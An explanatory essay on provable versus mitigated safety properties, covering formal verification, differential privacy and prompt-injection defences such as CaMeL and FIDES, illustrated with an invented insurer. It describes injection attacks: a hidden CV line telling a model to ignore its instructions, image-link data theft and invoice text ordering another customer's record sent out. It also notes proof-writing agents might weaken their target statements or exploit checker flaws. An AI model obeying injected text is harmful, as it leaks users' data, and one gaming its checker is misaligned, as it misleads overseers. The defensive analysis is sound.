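# Guaranteed and mitigated safety properties, and how acceptable risk is set for internal and external AI tools

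## What it means to guarantee or to mitigate a safety property

A safety property is a statement that a system never does a specified bad thing, such as showing one customer another customer's record. Computer scientists have used the term since the 1970s, and they distinguish it from claims that a system eventually does something useful. A program that refuses every request can satisfy its safety properties and still be useless. The developers of an AI system can prove some safety properties under stated assumptions. For others, they can only make failures rarer or less harmful. For example, programmers know how to rule out SQL injection, but nobody yet knows how to rule out prompt injection, an attack on the language models behind today's AI assistants.

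### SQL injection and prompt injection

SQL is the language in which most business programs send commands to a database. Suppose a web page asks for a user name, and the program pastes whatever the visitor types into a command, between quotation marks:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'`

A visitor who types `tom' or '1'='1` changes the command itself. The quotation mark after "tom" closes the name early, and the database receives this:

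`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'`

Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row in the table, so the database returns everybody's balance. The database ran part of the visitor's data as a command.

The remedy is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the command in advance, with a question mark where the name belongs, and passes the name to the database separately. The database then looks for a user whose name is the whole string `tom' or '1'='1`, as OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains (OWASP is a non-profit that publishes security advice). No name passed this way can alter the command, because the database never reads it as SQL, so the programmer does not have to foresee or recognise the attack.

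This guarantee covers only the queries that programmers write with parameters. They cannot pass a table name or a sort order as a parameter, so OWASP advises choosing those from a fixed list in the code. MySQL, a widely used database, has offered the technique since 2004. Twenty years later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI still had to issue an alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), after attackers used SQL injection against a file-transfer product and affected thousands of organisations. Some developers instead try to remove dangerous characters from the input, but CISA and the FBI call that approach brittle and say that attackers frequently get round it.

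Prompt injection looks like the same mistake as SQL injection. A language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text and adds it to the text. Developers steer the model with plain-language instructions, which they put in the same text, the prompt, as the material it is to work on. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C argues that the likeness is dangerous. His example is a recruiter's system instructed to score whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model does so, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction, even though the candidate never had access to the system. Security researchers call this indirect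 prompt injection. The hidden line could also be in an email, a web page or a shared document.

A parameterised query works because a database engine treats commands and data differently. David C wrote that a language model cannot rely on such a distinction, because there is "only ever 'next token'". *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) traces the problem to grammar. SQL's grammar lets a parser tell code from data, but English has no grammar that marks one sentence as an order and the next as something merely to read. Training also teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Putting markers around the CV and adding a warning not to obey anything between them helps somewhat, but both are just more text that the model uses to predict the next token. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*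 (2026) counts such measures as useful practice that creates no hard security boundary.

David C thought it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that programmers can mitigate SQL injection. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space with no enforced separation between them. The proof leaves open a design that does enforce a separation, and researchers are trying to build one. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) applied a fixed rotation to the numbers that represent each token of data, so that the same word is represented differently depending on whether it arrives as instruction or as data. Their models separated the two much better and resisted more attacks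 on standard tests, but these results don't prove that no input gets through. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a researcher who contributes to OWASP, still described prompt injection as an unsolved architectural problem.

The damage from an injection depends on what the model can do. An agent is a system that relies on an AI model to decide on actions and carry them out without a person directing each step. It acts through tool calls, in which the model writes a function's name and input values, and an ordinary program runs the function. David C suggested thinking of such a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can talk into misusing its privileges. Developers should therefore assume that some injections will succeed, ask what the worst outcome would be if the attacker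 controlled the tools directly, and constrain the system's actions with safeguards that contain no language model. He endorsed the rule that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. He added that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

### From kinds of defence to kinds of property

In a July 2025 post on how it defends its products against indirect prompt injection, Microsoft divided defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A probabilistic defence reduces the likelihood of an attack but may not prevent or detect every instance. A deterministic defence is a design choice that guarantees a particular attack will not succeed, even if parts of the system, such as the language model, behave randomly.

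Microsoft's Copilot assistant uses both guaranteed and probabilistic protections. One of the probabilistic protections, Spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it more easily. It may put random delimiters around the text, insert a special character between all the words, or encode the whole passage. A classifier named Prompt Shields, trained on known attacks, then looks for injections. If a detector is itself a language model, an attacker can aim instructions at it too. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of CV screening, concludes that a filter is worth having, partly for the evidence it gives a human reviewer, but that an operator should not rely on it.

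Copilot's deterministic defenses include blocking one method of data theft. Injected text makes the model write an image link to the attacker's server, with the user's private data in the address. The user's browser then loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker. Once the application blocks such images, this method fails even if the model follows the injected text.

Microsoft's definitions describe defences. What a customer or a regulator wants to know about is an outcome, and so the definitions here attach to properties:

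- A guaranteed property is a safety property that someone has shown to hold for every input covered by stated assumptions, or to fail with at most a proven probability.
- A mitigated property is a safety property whose failures someone has made rarer or less harmful, with no proof of how often it fails.

Let X be the set of inputs that the assumptions cover, and B the bad event. A guarantee is a bound, derived from an argument about the design, that holds for every x in X: the probability of B is at most some number ε, which is zero in the strictest case. The bound has to hold for every x because an attacker chooses the input and will look for the worst one. A mitigation lowers the probability of B on the inputs that testers tried, or reduces the damage when B happens, but leaves the worst case unknown.

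A guaranteed property can involve chance. If a payment system releases money only to someone who enters a secret code of 128 random bits, an attacker who knows nothing about the code and makes n guesses succeeds with probability at most n/2^128. After a trillion guesses, that is still less than one in 10^26. This bound follows from arithmetic and the assumption that the code is random and secret. A test in which a filter caught 990 of 1,000 attacks doesn't provide a similar bound, because the result describes only those attacks.

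A single deterministic defence is not enough to guarantee a safety property. Blocking images guarantees that no data leaves through an image, but Microsoft lists other routes: links that the user clicks, tools that write to public places, and covert channels, in which an outside observer learns one bit from whether the model called a tool. To guarantee that no private data leaves, the developer has to close every route and show that the list of routes is complete, which is often harder.

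### Why the label belongs to the whole system

People often call a model safe or a product secure. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues against calling a model safe, and compares a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts several of their points but holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. O'Keefe has a point about where to intervene, since training a model to resist injection is plainly worth doing. But the two definitions above concern what a claim is about. The claim that no customer sees another's record, for example, is about everything between the database and the customer's screen.

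*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas work on the most advanced AI models usually looks at factors that do not depend on any one application. The same model can thus be part of one system that guarantees a property and another that does not. A single system can also have both guaranteed and mitigated properties, as Copilot does, so "guaranteed" never describes a product as a whole.

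Deciding which of a system's safety properties are guaranteed and which are mitigated requires a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what they can reach and what they want. Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that in August 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to draw up a threat model covering an agent's prompts, tools, networks and accessible services, and not to rely solely on safeguards inside the AI model. NIST's glossary entry on *residual risk* defines it as the portion of risk remaining after security measures. Guaranteed properties also leave some residual risk, because their assumptions can turn out to be false.

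### An invented insurer

The running example is an invented insurer with two assistants, both built on a language model. The staff assistant searches company documents and answers employees' questions. The customer assistant reads claims emails, looks up accounts and issues refunds.

Real insurers are close to this. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance regulator, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that 64% of their uses of generative AI were internal and 36% faced customers. Most of the uses were still trials. According to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), only 84 of the 957 uses were agents, 49 of them for customers. Chatbots that give information on claims were already in service, but an agent that pays refunds would go further. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, including the NCSC, advised in May 2026 that organisations should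 use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

The insurer cares about four properties:

1. No customer sees another customer's record.
2. No refund above a set limit goes out without approval.
3. Confidential text does not appear in answers.
4. Answers are accurate.

The record property looks provable. The insurer can write the look-up tool so that it takes the customer's identity from the login and fetches only that customer's rows, regardless of the model's output. The model cannot reveal a row that never enters its prompt. Parameterised queries alone would not achieve this. As OWASP warns, an attacker can swap one valid value for another, so a well-formed query could still request somebody else's account. The check also has to run on every request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent, much like the insurer's, that kept relying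 on stored permission decisions after an attacker had compromised a scheduling component. The attacker went on to reach billing and refunds. A customer's claims email may also quote another driver's details, and someone has to decide whether those count as a record.

The refund property also looks provable, and more easily, because a few lines of ordinary code in the refund tool can block any refund over the limit that a person hasn't approved. But the wording matters. If the limit is £200 per refund, an injected email could obtain four refunds of £150, or £600 in total, without any approval. The property also guarantees only that a person approved the payment, and people sometimes approve fraudulent claims.

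Whether the confidentiality property is provable depends on what the insurer means by it. Access controls can keep a document labelled "confidential" away from any employee who lacks permission, before the staff assistant searches anything. A program can also block answers that copy a long passage from such a document word for word. But a model can paraphrase a secret, and no known check recognises every paraphrase. Both controls also miss confidential documents that lack the label. If the insurer means that no confidential information ever appears in any form, the property is probably a mitigated one.

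Accuracy is the hardest property to prove, and it looks provable only in narrow cases. If the customer assistant copied an account balance directly from the database, the insurer could guarantee that the figure on the screen matches the figure on file. It could not guarantee an answer about whether a policy covers a slow leak behind a kitchen wall, because no program can check that answer against an exact rule, and two experienced claims handlers might disagree about it. The insurers in EIOPA's survey named inaccurate output as the top risk of generative AI.

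The insurer still has to decide which standard to demand for each property. A proof takes engineering time and usually restricts what the assistant can do, so the insurer may reasonably think that one is not needed to rule out wrong answers to employees about the office car park.

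## What a formal guarantee proves and what it assumes

Before the insurer pays for a proof, it needs to know what the proof would establish. Formal guarantees share a general form:

*For every input x in a set X, if the assumptions A hold, the system satisfies the specification P.*

The refund limit is simple enough to prove in a paragraph. Suppose the refund tool's only rule is to refuse any request for more than £200 that no person has approved, and to pay all others. The bad event is an unapproved payment of more than £200. Every request is either for £200 or less, for more than £200 with approval, or for more than £200 without approval. Paying either of the first two kinds is not the bad event, and the tool refuses the third. The bad event therefore never happens, and the proof requires no test refunds.

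Here X is the set of all requests that reach the tool, and P is the statement that no unapproved payment over £200 goes out. A contains the assumptions: no other program can pay refunds, only a person can mark a refund as approved, and the bank pays the amount the tool checked. The trusted base is the code, hardware and people that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the refund rule, it includes the processor, the staff who approve payments, and the compiler, which translates the programmer's code into machine instructions.

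Real programs have too many cases to work through on paper, so in formal verification, engineers describe the program and its specification in a mathematical language, and software called a proof checker checks every step of the proof. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) contrasts this with testing. A test that finds a bug establishes that a failure exists, and anyone can look at the bug report. A proof establishes the much stronger claim that there are no failures in any of the cases it covers, and one mistake in the underlying definitions can invalidate the whole claim.

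### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. seL4 is a small kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler (instructions written by hand for a particular processor), according to Klein, Andronick and colleagues in *seL4*. Its developers proved that the C code is consistent with a specification of what the kernel should do. They assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. Klein (2009) writes, "we prove everything else".

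The proof also rules out several common programming errors in the kernel, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Later work extended the proofs to security. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains them, announced in August 2026 that it had proved confidentiality for seL4 on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM processor design. Confidentiality means that an application running on the kernel cannot learn information without authorisation. The company had already proved functional correctness and integrity on that design, so the security proofs there are now complete. The seL4 project warns that not every property has been proved for every platform and configuration, so an organisation that relies on the proofs has to check that they cover the version it runs.

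The proofs now also rest on fewer assumptions. On some platforms they extend to the compiled program, so users no longer need to trust the compiler or the linker, which joins pieces of compiled code. But the seL4 project says that faults may remain in the handwritten assembly, boot code and cache-management code, which people have reviewed by hand. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* adds that the hardware must work as the formal model predicts, be free of tampering and run within its operating conditions.

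The hardware assumption is a serious limitation. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks in which a program infers secret data from traces left in a processor's caches. The seL4 proofs leave most details of the caches out of the model, so such an attack can succeed without contradicting any theorem.

If the insurer ran its customer assistant on seL4, the kernel could stop another program on the same machine from reading the assistant's memory, but not stop the assistant from showing Mrs Patel's record to Mr Jones, because the assistant has permission to read both customers' records. Ruling that out would require a separate proof about the look-up tool.

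### How a correct proof can leave a system unsafe

A smaller program, lean-zip, shows how much can lie outside a proof. Ten AI agents wrote it as a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte gives back the original.

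kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, removed the proofs and documentation and set a Claude agent to attack the program. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on enormous numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. After more than 105 million runs it had found no memory errors in the verified application code. It did find two bugs elsewhere.

One bug was in the code that reads the header of a ZIP archive. The developers had proved nothing about that code. The header of a 156-byte file can list the size of its contents as several exabytes. The program tried to allocate that much memory without checking the figure, and crashed.

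The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates n + 24 bytes of memory. On a 64-bit computer, a sum that reaches 2^64 wraps round and starts again from zero. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum comes out as 23, so the runtime allocates only 23 bytes and then tries to read a vast amount of data into them. This failure was in the trusted base and affected every version of Lean up to that time.

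The round-trip theorem's X contains only data that the program itself has compressed, so the theorem does not cover a file that an attacker built without a compressor. Its P is also weaker than it looks, because a program that returned every file unchanged in both directions would satisfy it. The lean-zip developers avoided this problem by proving further theorems about the compression format, but a buyer who read only the round-trip theorem could not tell whether the program compresses anything.

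In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested the code of three formally verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Most came from false assumptions about the environment in which the verified code runs. Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects that code to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. The team then built a toolkit to test the three areas where the bugs were found, and it detected 13 of the 16.

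Proof worked where the developers applied it, but a system described as "verified" can still have bugs, and here they clustered at the boundaries between the proved parts and the rest of the system. These boundaries are small enough to test thoroughly, as the toolkit showed. For the insurer's record property, one such boundary is the login. Even if the look-up tool provably fetches only the rows of the customer who logged in, a thief who logs in with that customer's password can read the record without making the theorem false.

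### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification used to be so slow that few organisations considered it. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this, and argued that proofs suit language models unusually well because if a model produces a nonsensical proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. A fuzz test already contains a small program that feeds inputs to a library, and it also contains an expectation of what should not happen. The team turned that expectation into a formal property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof in the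 language of the proof assistant Rocq, and Rocq's small core checker, called the kernel, checked the proof.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the terms of the guarantee, which fit the general form closely:

| Part | What it was in this project |
|---|---|
| X | Every input under 64 MB, at 239 entry points across the 123 libraries |
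| P | The program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion |
| A | A single-threaded, statically linked program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed memory budget and Linux behaving as modelled |
| Trusted base | The models of the processor and of Linux, the statement of each property, Rocq's kernel and the real hardware |

The proofs cover every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could test only a negligible fraction of them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

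The guarantee is still much narrower than a claim that 123 libraries are free of bugs. It covers only the specified entry points, and a library usually has functions that its fuzz tests never call. It also covers only crashes, so an image decoder could satisfy it and still produce the wrong picture. Where Claude had to patch a bug first, the proof applies to the patched code and does not help users of the old version. The proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V processors, which most laptops and servers do not have, and they do not carry over to other compilations of the same source. OpenNET also notes that the proofs do not cover threading, dynamic linking or faulty hardware. Attempts to prove some targets failed, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those.

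Nobody has to trust the compiler when a proof covers the compiled program, which is a large advantage. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reported a similar proof that follows a Linux program from start to finish on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. The approach also works for any programming language, since every language ends up as machine instructions. Keles welcomes this but still thinks a huge amount must be taken on trust, because someone has to check that the models of the processor and of Linux match the real ones.

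In *AlphaProof Code*, a Google DeepMind project, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the software behind the Signal messaging app. AI agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a reviewer can leave to the proof checker. But a person still has to read the roughly 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and definitions of the processor's behaviour that the proof rests on, because an error there would make the theorem true of something other than Signal.

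The team also had a person guide the agent that wrote the specifications, while separate agents wrote the proofs autonomously. Lean's kernel accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification. Otherwise, an agent trying to produce a proof could succeed by weakening the statement it had to prove. Keles notes that people discussing new Lean proofs now also consider the possibility that a language model has exploited a flaw in the kernel itself.

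Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification services, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that now that proofs are easy to produce, the bottleneck is specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. In one part of Anthropic's project, for example, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a description of how CPython, the standard version of Python, behaves. To check that description, the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both the interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so programs exposed known edge cases where the two differ. A proof about the interpreter alone could not have revealed these differences.

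Keles would like people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of which program have been verified. This is sound advice for buyers. When a supplier tells the insurer that its document search is formally verified, the insurer should ask for X, A, P and the trusted base in writing.

### Bounds on probability

The proofs above show that the bad event never happens inside X as long as A holds. Other proofs only limit the probability of the bad event, as in the earlier example of a secret code of 128 random bits. Differential privacy, the best-known case in data protection, limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006.

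Let M be a procedure that involves chance, such as a program that publishes statistics with random noise added. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

where e is about 2.718. The smaller ε is, the less the result depends on any one person's record. If ε is zero, the result does not depend on anyone's record, which makes it perfectly private and useless.

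Suppose the insurer wants to know how many of its 1,000 employees have pasted a customer's details into an outside chatbot. Few would admit it, so each employee tosses a coin in private. On heads, the employee answers truthfully. On tails, the employee tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

An employee who has done it says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and one who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4. For either answer, the larger probability is three times the smaller, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. A manager who thought there was a 10% chance that a particular employee had done it should raise that to only 25% after hearing a "yes". The insurer can still estimate the total. If 300 people say "yes" and about 250 would have said it had everyone been innocent, the insurer can estimate from the extra 50 that about 100 employees have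 done it.

Nobody measured the factor of three. It follows from the coins, and it holds however much the manager already knows about the employee.

The bound has its own assumptions. If the insurer asks the same question ten times, with fresh coins each time, the factor can grow to 3^10, or 59,049, which is too large to protect privacy. The specification also permits inferences that an employee might dislike. If the survey suggests that nearly everyone in one team has used the chatbot, a manager will suspect each member of that team, including one who never took part. The trusted base can fail here too. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that a standard way of adding noise on a computer leaked information that it should have hidden in theory, because the proof assumed exact real numbers and computers round them.

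Other probability bounds assume independence. If two detectors each miss at most one attack in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same attack at most once in a million. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) mentions this kind of reasoning for groups of models that look for malicious inputs. But wording that fools one model may well fool the other. The multiplication would still be correct, but both detectors could miss as many as one attack in 1,000, which is 1,000 times the calculated bound.

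### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

In the same paper, 17 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that developers of powerful AI systems should provide quantitative guarantees about what those systems do in the world, which goes much further than bounds on individual components. They argue that tests cannot provide these guarantees because testers may miss serious failures and an adversary may be better at finding them. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. The rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

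A guaranteed safe AI system, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, needs three components:

- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. It should include every possible future effect that matters to the specification.
- A **safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. It should express how much risk society will tolerate, ideally after collective deliberation.
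- A **verifier** produces the guarantee that the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model.

In the general form, the specification is P and the world model is most of A. The seL4 developers needed a model of a processor, which other engineers had designed to follow exact rules. The proposal would need models of traffic, laboratories or power grids.

The paper accepts guarantees of different strengths. The strongest is a formal proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs. The next strongest is a reliable upper limit on the probability that it fails. Where neither is available, the paper would accept an estimate of that limit that approaches the right answer as computing power increases. This estimate may be too low when the computation stops, so a property that rests on it is only a mitigated property.

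They also propose shortening the period a guarantee must cover. An operator could deploy a system for a limited time, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves another period. A related design pairs an advanced controller with a simple, cautious one. The verifier then has to show only that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next step or two, which is much easier than proving the advanced controller will never make a mistake.

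Specifications are a harder problem. The paper gives the example of an AI system that never takes an action that may plausibly harm a human. To prove this, someone would first have to define harm and causation mathematically. Theories of both exist, but the paper acknowledges that neither is easy to formalise in general.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that proofs about software will not, in the near term, provide strong guarantees against the major threats from AI, though he does not dispute that such proofs work. Two of the proposal's co-authors have replied to criticisms of this kind.

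Dickson's main premise is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain faults in the code, but not a defective transistor or a bad landing. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

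The reply accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model and that no model matches the world perfectly, but adds that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a proof can rest on a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not what the temperature will be. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it includes everything that could happen and some things that could not. A monitor can also compare the running system with the model and switch to a cautious backup when the two differ.

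This answers the objection that a model must be perfect to be useful. The main difficulty remains, because no proof can show that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Somebody has to establish that through measurement and scientific knowledge. The evidence can be very strong for a well-studied machine, but it may be weak in a new environment with an intelligent adversary.

Dickson also argues that the worst threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he says, one would have to simulate its effects on a whole human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

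One co-author replies that a cautious test could be far simpler. A virus must enter a cell to infect it, so the test could check whether any of the virus's proteins can interact with proteins on the surface of human cells in a way that lets it in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. The other co-author says that under the proposal, a safety board would list the permitted sequences and the proof would show that the synthesis machine makes nothing else, and that the proposal never involved predicting harm from a sequence.

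Both replies make the problem easier by changing P. The cell-entry test addresses infection, which is only one way DNA can do harm. Engineers might be able to prove the property based on the list, but the board then makes the biological judgement and becomes part of the trusted base. If the board approves a dangerous sequence, the machine will make it and the theorem will still be true. The narrower guarantee could still be very useful, since many existing machines will make whatever the customer orders.

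Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect enough data to start such a simulation. Google's researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The reply to this objection is stronger, because proving a bound, unlike making an exact prediction, often doesn't require exact starting data. An engineer can show that a lift cable will hold without knowing what each passenger weighs, as long as the total stays under a limit.

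His fourth premise is that advances in AI will not help with the modelling until it is too late. Those who replied in early 2025 cited rapid progress in automated theorem proving and expected AI to help people write formal models as well. Later work on proofs about software supports their view. Within two years, Claude had proved properties of 123 libraries and Google DeepMind's agents had done the same for Signal. Both projects started with detailed knowledge of how the processor behaves, so they provide little evidence about physical systems such as epidemics or power grids, where building the model may be harder than the proof.

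A further objection is that a proof is worthless if the operator has quietly installed a different program from the one it covers. Cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular version of a system, but the co-author who suggests them agrees that one must also trust that no one has tampered with the hardware. seL4's developers make the same assumption.

Another sceptic, who attended the workshop where the paper took shape, complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but switch to advanced AI in general to argue that they are necessary. He wanted to see a working demonstration. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the paper came out, has since funded some of the groundwork. Its Safeguarded AI programme pays researchers to develop a language for writing world models that people can read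 and audit, and that can represent several kinds of uncertainty at once.

Dickson and the co-author who wrote the longer reply agree that the approach does not suit chatbots. Dickson doubts that anyone could specify misinformation, since a true statement can mislead when somebody takes it out of context. The co-author argues that natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety, and recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and software. That recommendation would cover the insurer's database and payment system, but not its assistant's conversations with customers.

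## Guarantees for systems built around language models

A developer can prove properties of the system around a language model, even though nobody can prove that the model itself will ignore an instruction hidden in an email. This is possible because a proof can cover every output the model might produce, as the proof about the insurer's refund limit does. Researchers have extended the idea from single tools to whole assistants. In their designs, ordinary code decides which data may flow where and which actions may run, and the language model works within those limits.

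### CaMeL

The best-known of these designs is CaMeL, from the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). It builds on the dual-LLM (large language model) pattern proposed by Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection. In this pattern, a privileged model plans the work and calls the tools, while a quarantined model with no tools processes untrusted text. The privileged model never receives that text and refers to the quarantined model's results only by name, so it can issue the instruction "show summary 1 to the user" without receiving the contents of summary 1.

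As Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), an attacker can still fool the quarantined model into returning the wrong email address, and the privileged model will then send a document there. CaMeL closes this gap by recording where every value came from and checking that record before each tool call.

Suppose a claims handler at the insurer types: "Refund Mrs Patel for the garage bill in her latest email, and send her claim summary to the address she gives there." The bill is for £40. Somebody at the garage has hidden instructions in the invoice for the model to send Mr Jones's record to an outside address, and to report that address as Mrs Patel's and the bill as £190.

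CaMeL first has the privileged model turn the handler's request into a plan, written in a restricted form of Python:

```
claim   = get_claim(4471)
email   = get_latest_email(claim)
amount  = ask_isolated_model("How much is the bill?", email, output=Money)
address = ask_isolated_model("What address does she give?", email, output=EmailAddress)
issue_refund(customer=claim.customer, amount=amount)
send_email(recipient=address, body=claim.summary)
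```

At this point, the privileged model has seen only the handler's request. The plan has no step that looks up Mr Jones, and nothing in the invoice can add one, because the plan is complete before any model reads the email.

An ordinary program, the interpreter, then runs the plan line by line. At the third line, it passes the email to the quarantined model. In the worst case, this model follows every instruction in the invoice. It still cannot look up Mr Jones, because it has no tools. It can only return an amount and an address, so it returns £190 and the attacker's address.

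The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. The email came from outside, so the interpreter labels it as untrusted. The amount and the address derive from the email and inherit that label. The customer's identity comes from the insurer's own database, so the interpreter labels it as trusted.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy the insurer has written. Suppose the policy has two rules. A refund may go only to a customer whose identity comes from the database, and any refund above £200 needs a person's approval. An email containing customer data may go only to an address from a trusted source. The refund passes, and Mrs Patel receives £190. The email fails, so the interpreter blocks it or asks the handler to approve the unfamiliar address.

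The attacker has therefore not obtained either customer's data, but the insurer has overpaid by £150. CaMeL followed the policy, which allowed an amount from an email to set a refund of up to £200. The insurer could forbid this, but then a person would have to approve every refund whose amount comes from an email.

The fixed plan provides what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but cannot add a new one. Control-flow integrity alone would have protected Mr Jones's record, but protecting Mrs Patel's summary also required the labels and the policy, because the planned email step was legitimate and only its address was wrong.

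### FIDES

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a technique that labels data by source and sensitivity and blocks the flows that the labels forbid. Computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system built around it. In FIDES, the model chooses each tool call after seeing the results of earlier ones, as agents usually do, so it does not need a complete plan at the start.

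Every piece of data in FIDES has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which is the set of people who may read it. Combined data takes the stricter label of each type. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one file, and Bob, Cara and Dev may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both. If either file is untrusted, the summary is too.

The system enforces two main policies. An agent may take a consequential action, such as paying a refund, only if no untrusted data influenced the choice. It may send data through a channel only if everyone who receives messages there is allowed to read that data. The second policy limits the damage from an injection but doesn't prevent one. A compromised assistant could send Mrs Patel's record only to people already entitled to see it.

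These rules would make an assistant nearly useless if applied crudely. After the model read one outside email, everything it did would count as untrusted, and it could no longer pay refunds. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted results in variables and shows the model only the variables' names. If a task depends on what an email says, the model can query an isolated model, much as in CaMeL.

FIDES can also restrict the form of the isolated model's answer. If the agent needs to know only whether an email asks for a refund, FIDES can limit the isolated model to answering yes or no. An attacker may be able to flip the answer, but cannot fit an instruction into it. The insurer can then let the agent act on the answer even though it comes from an untrusted source. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their experiments because most of the test tasks didn't need it.

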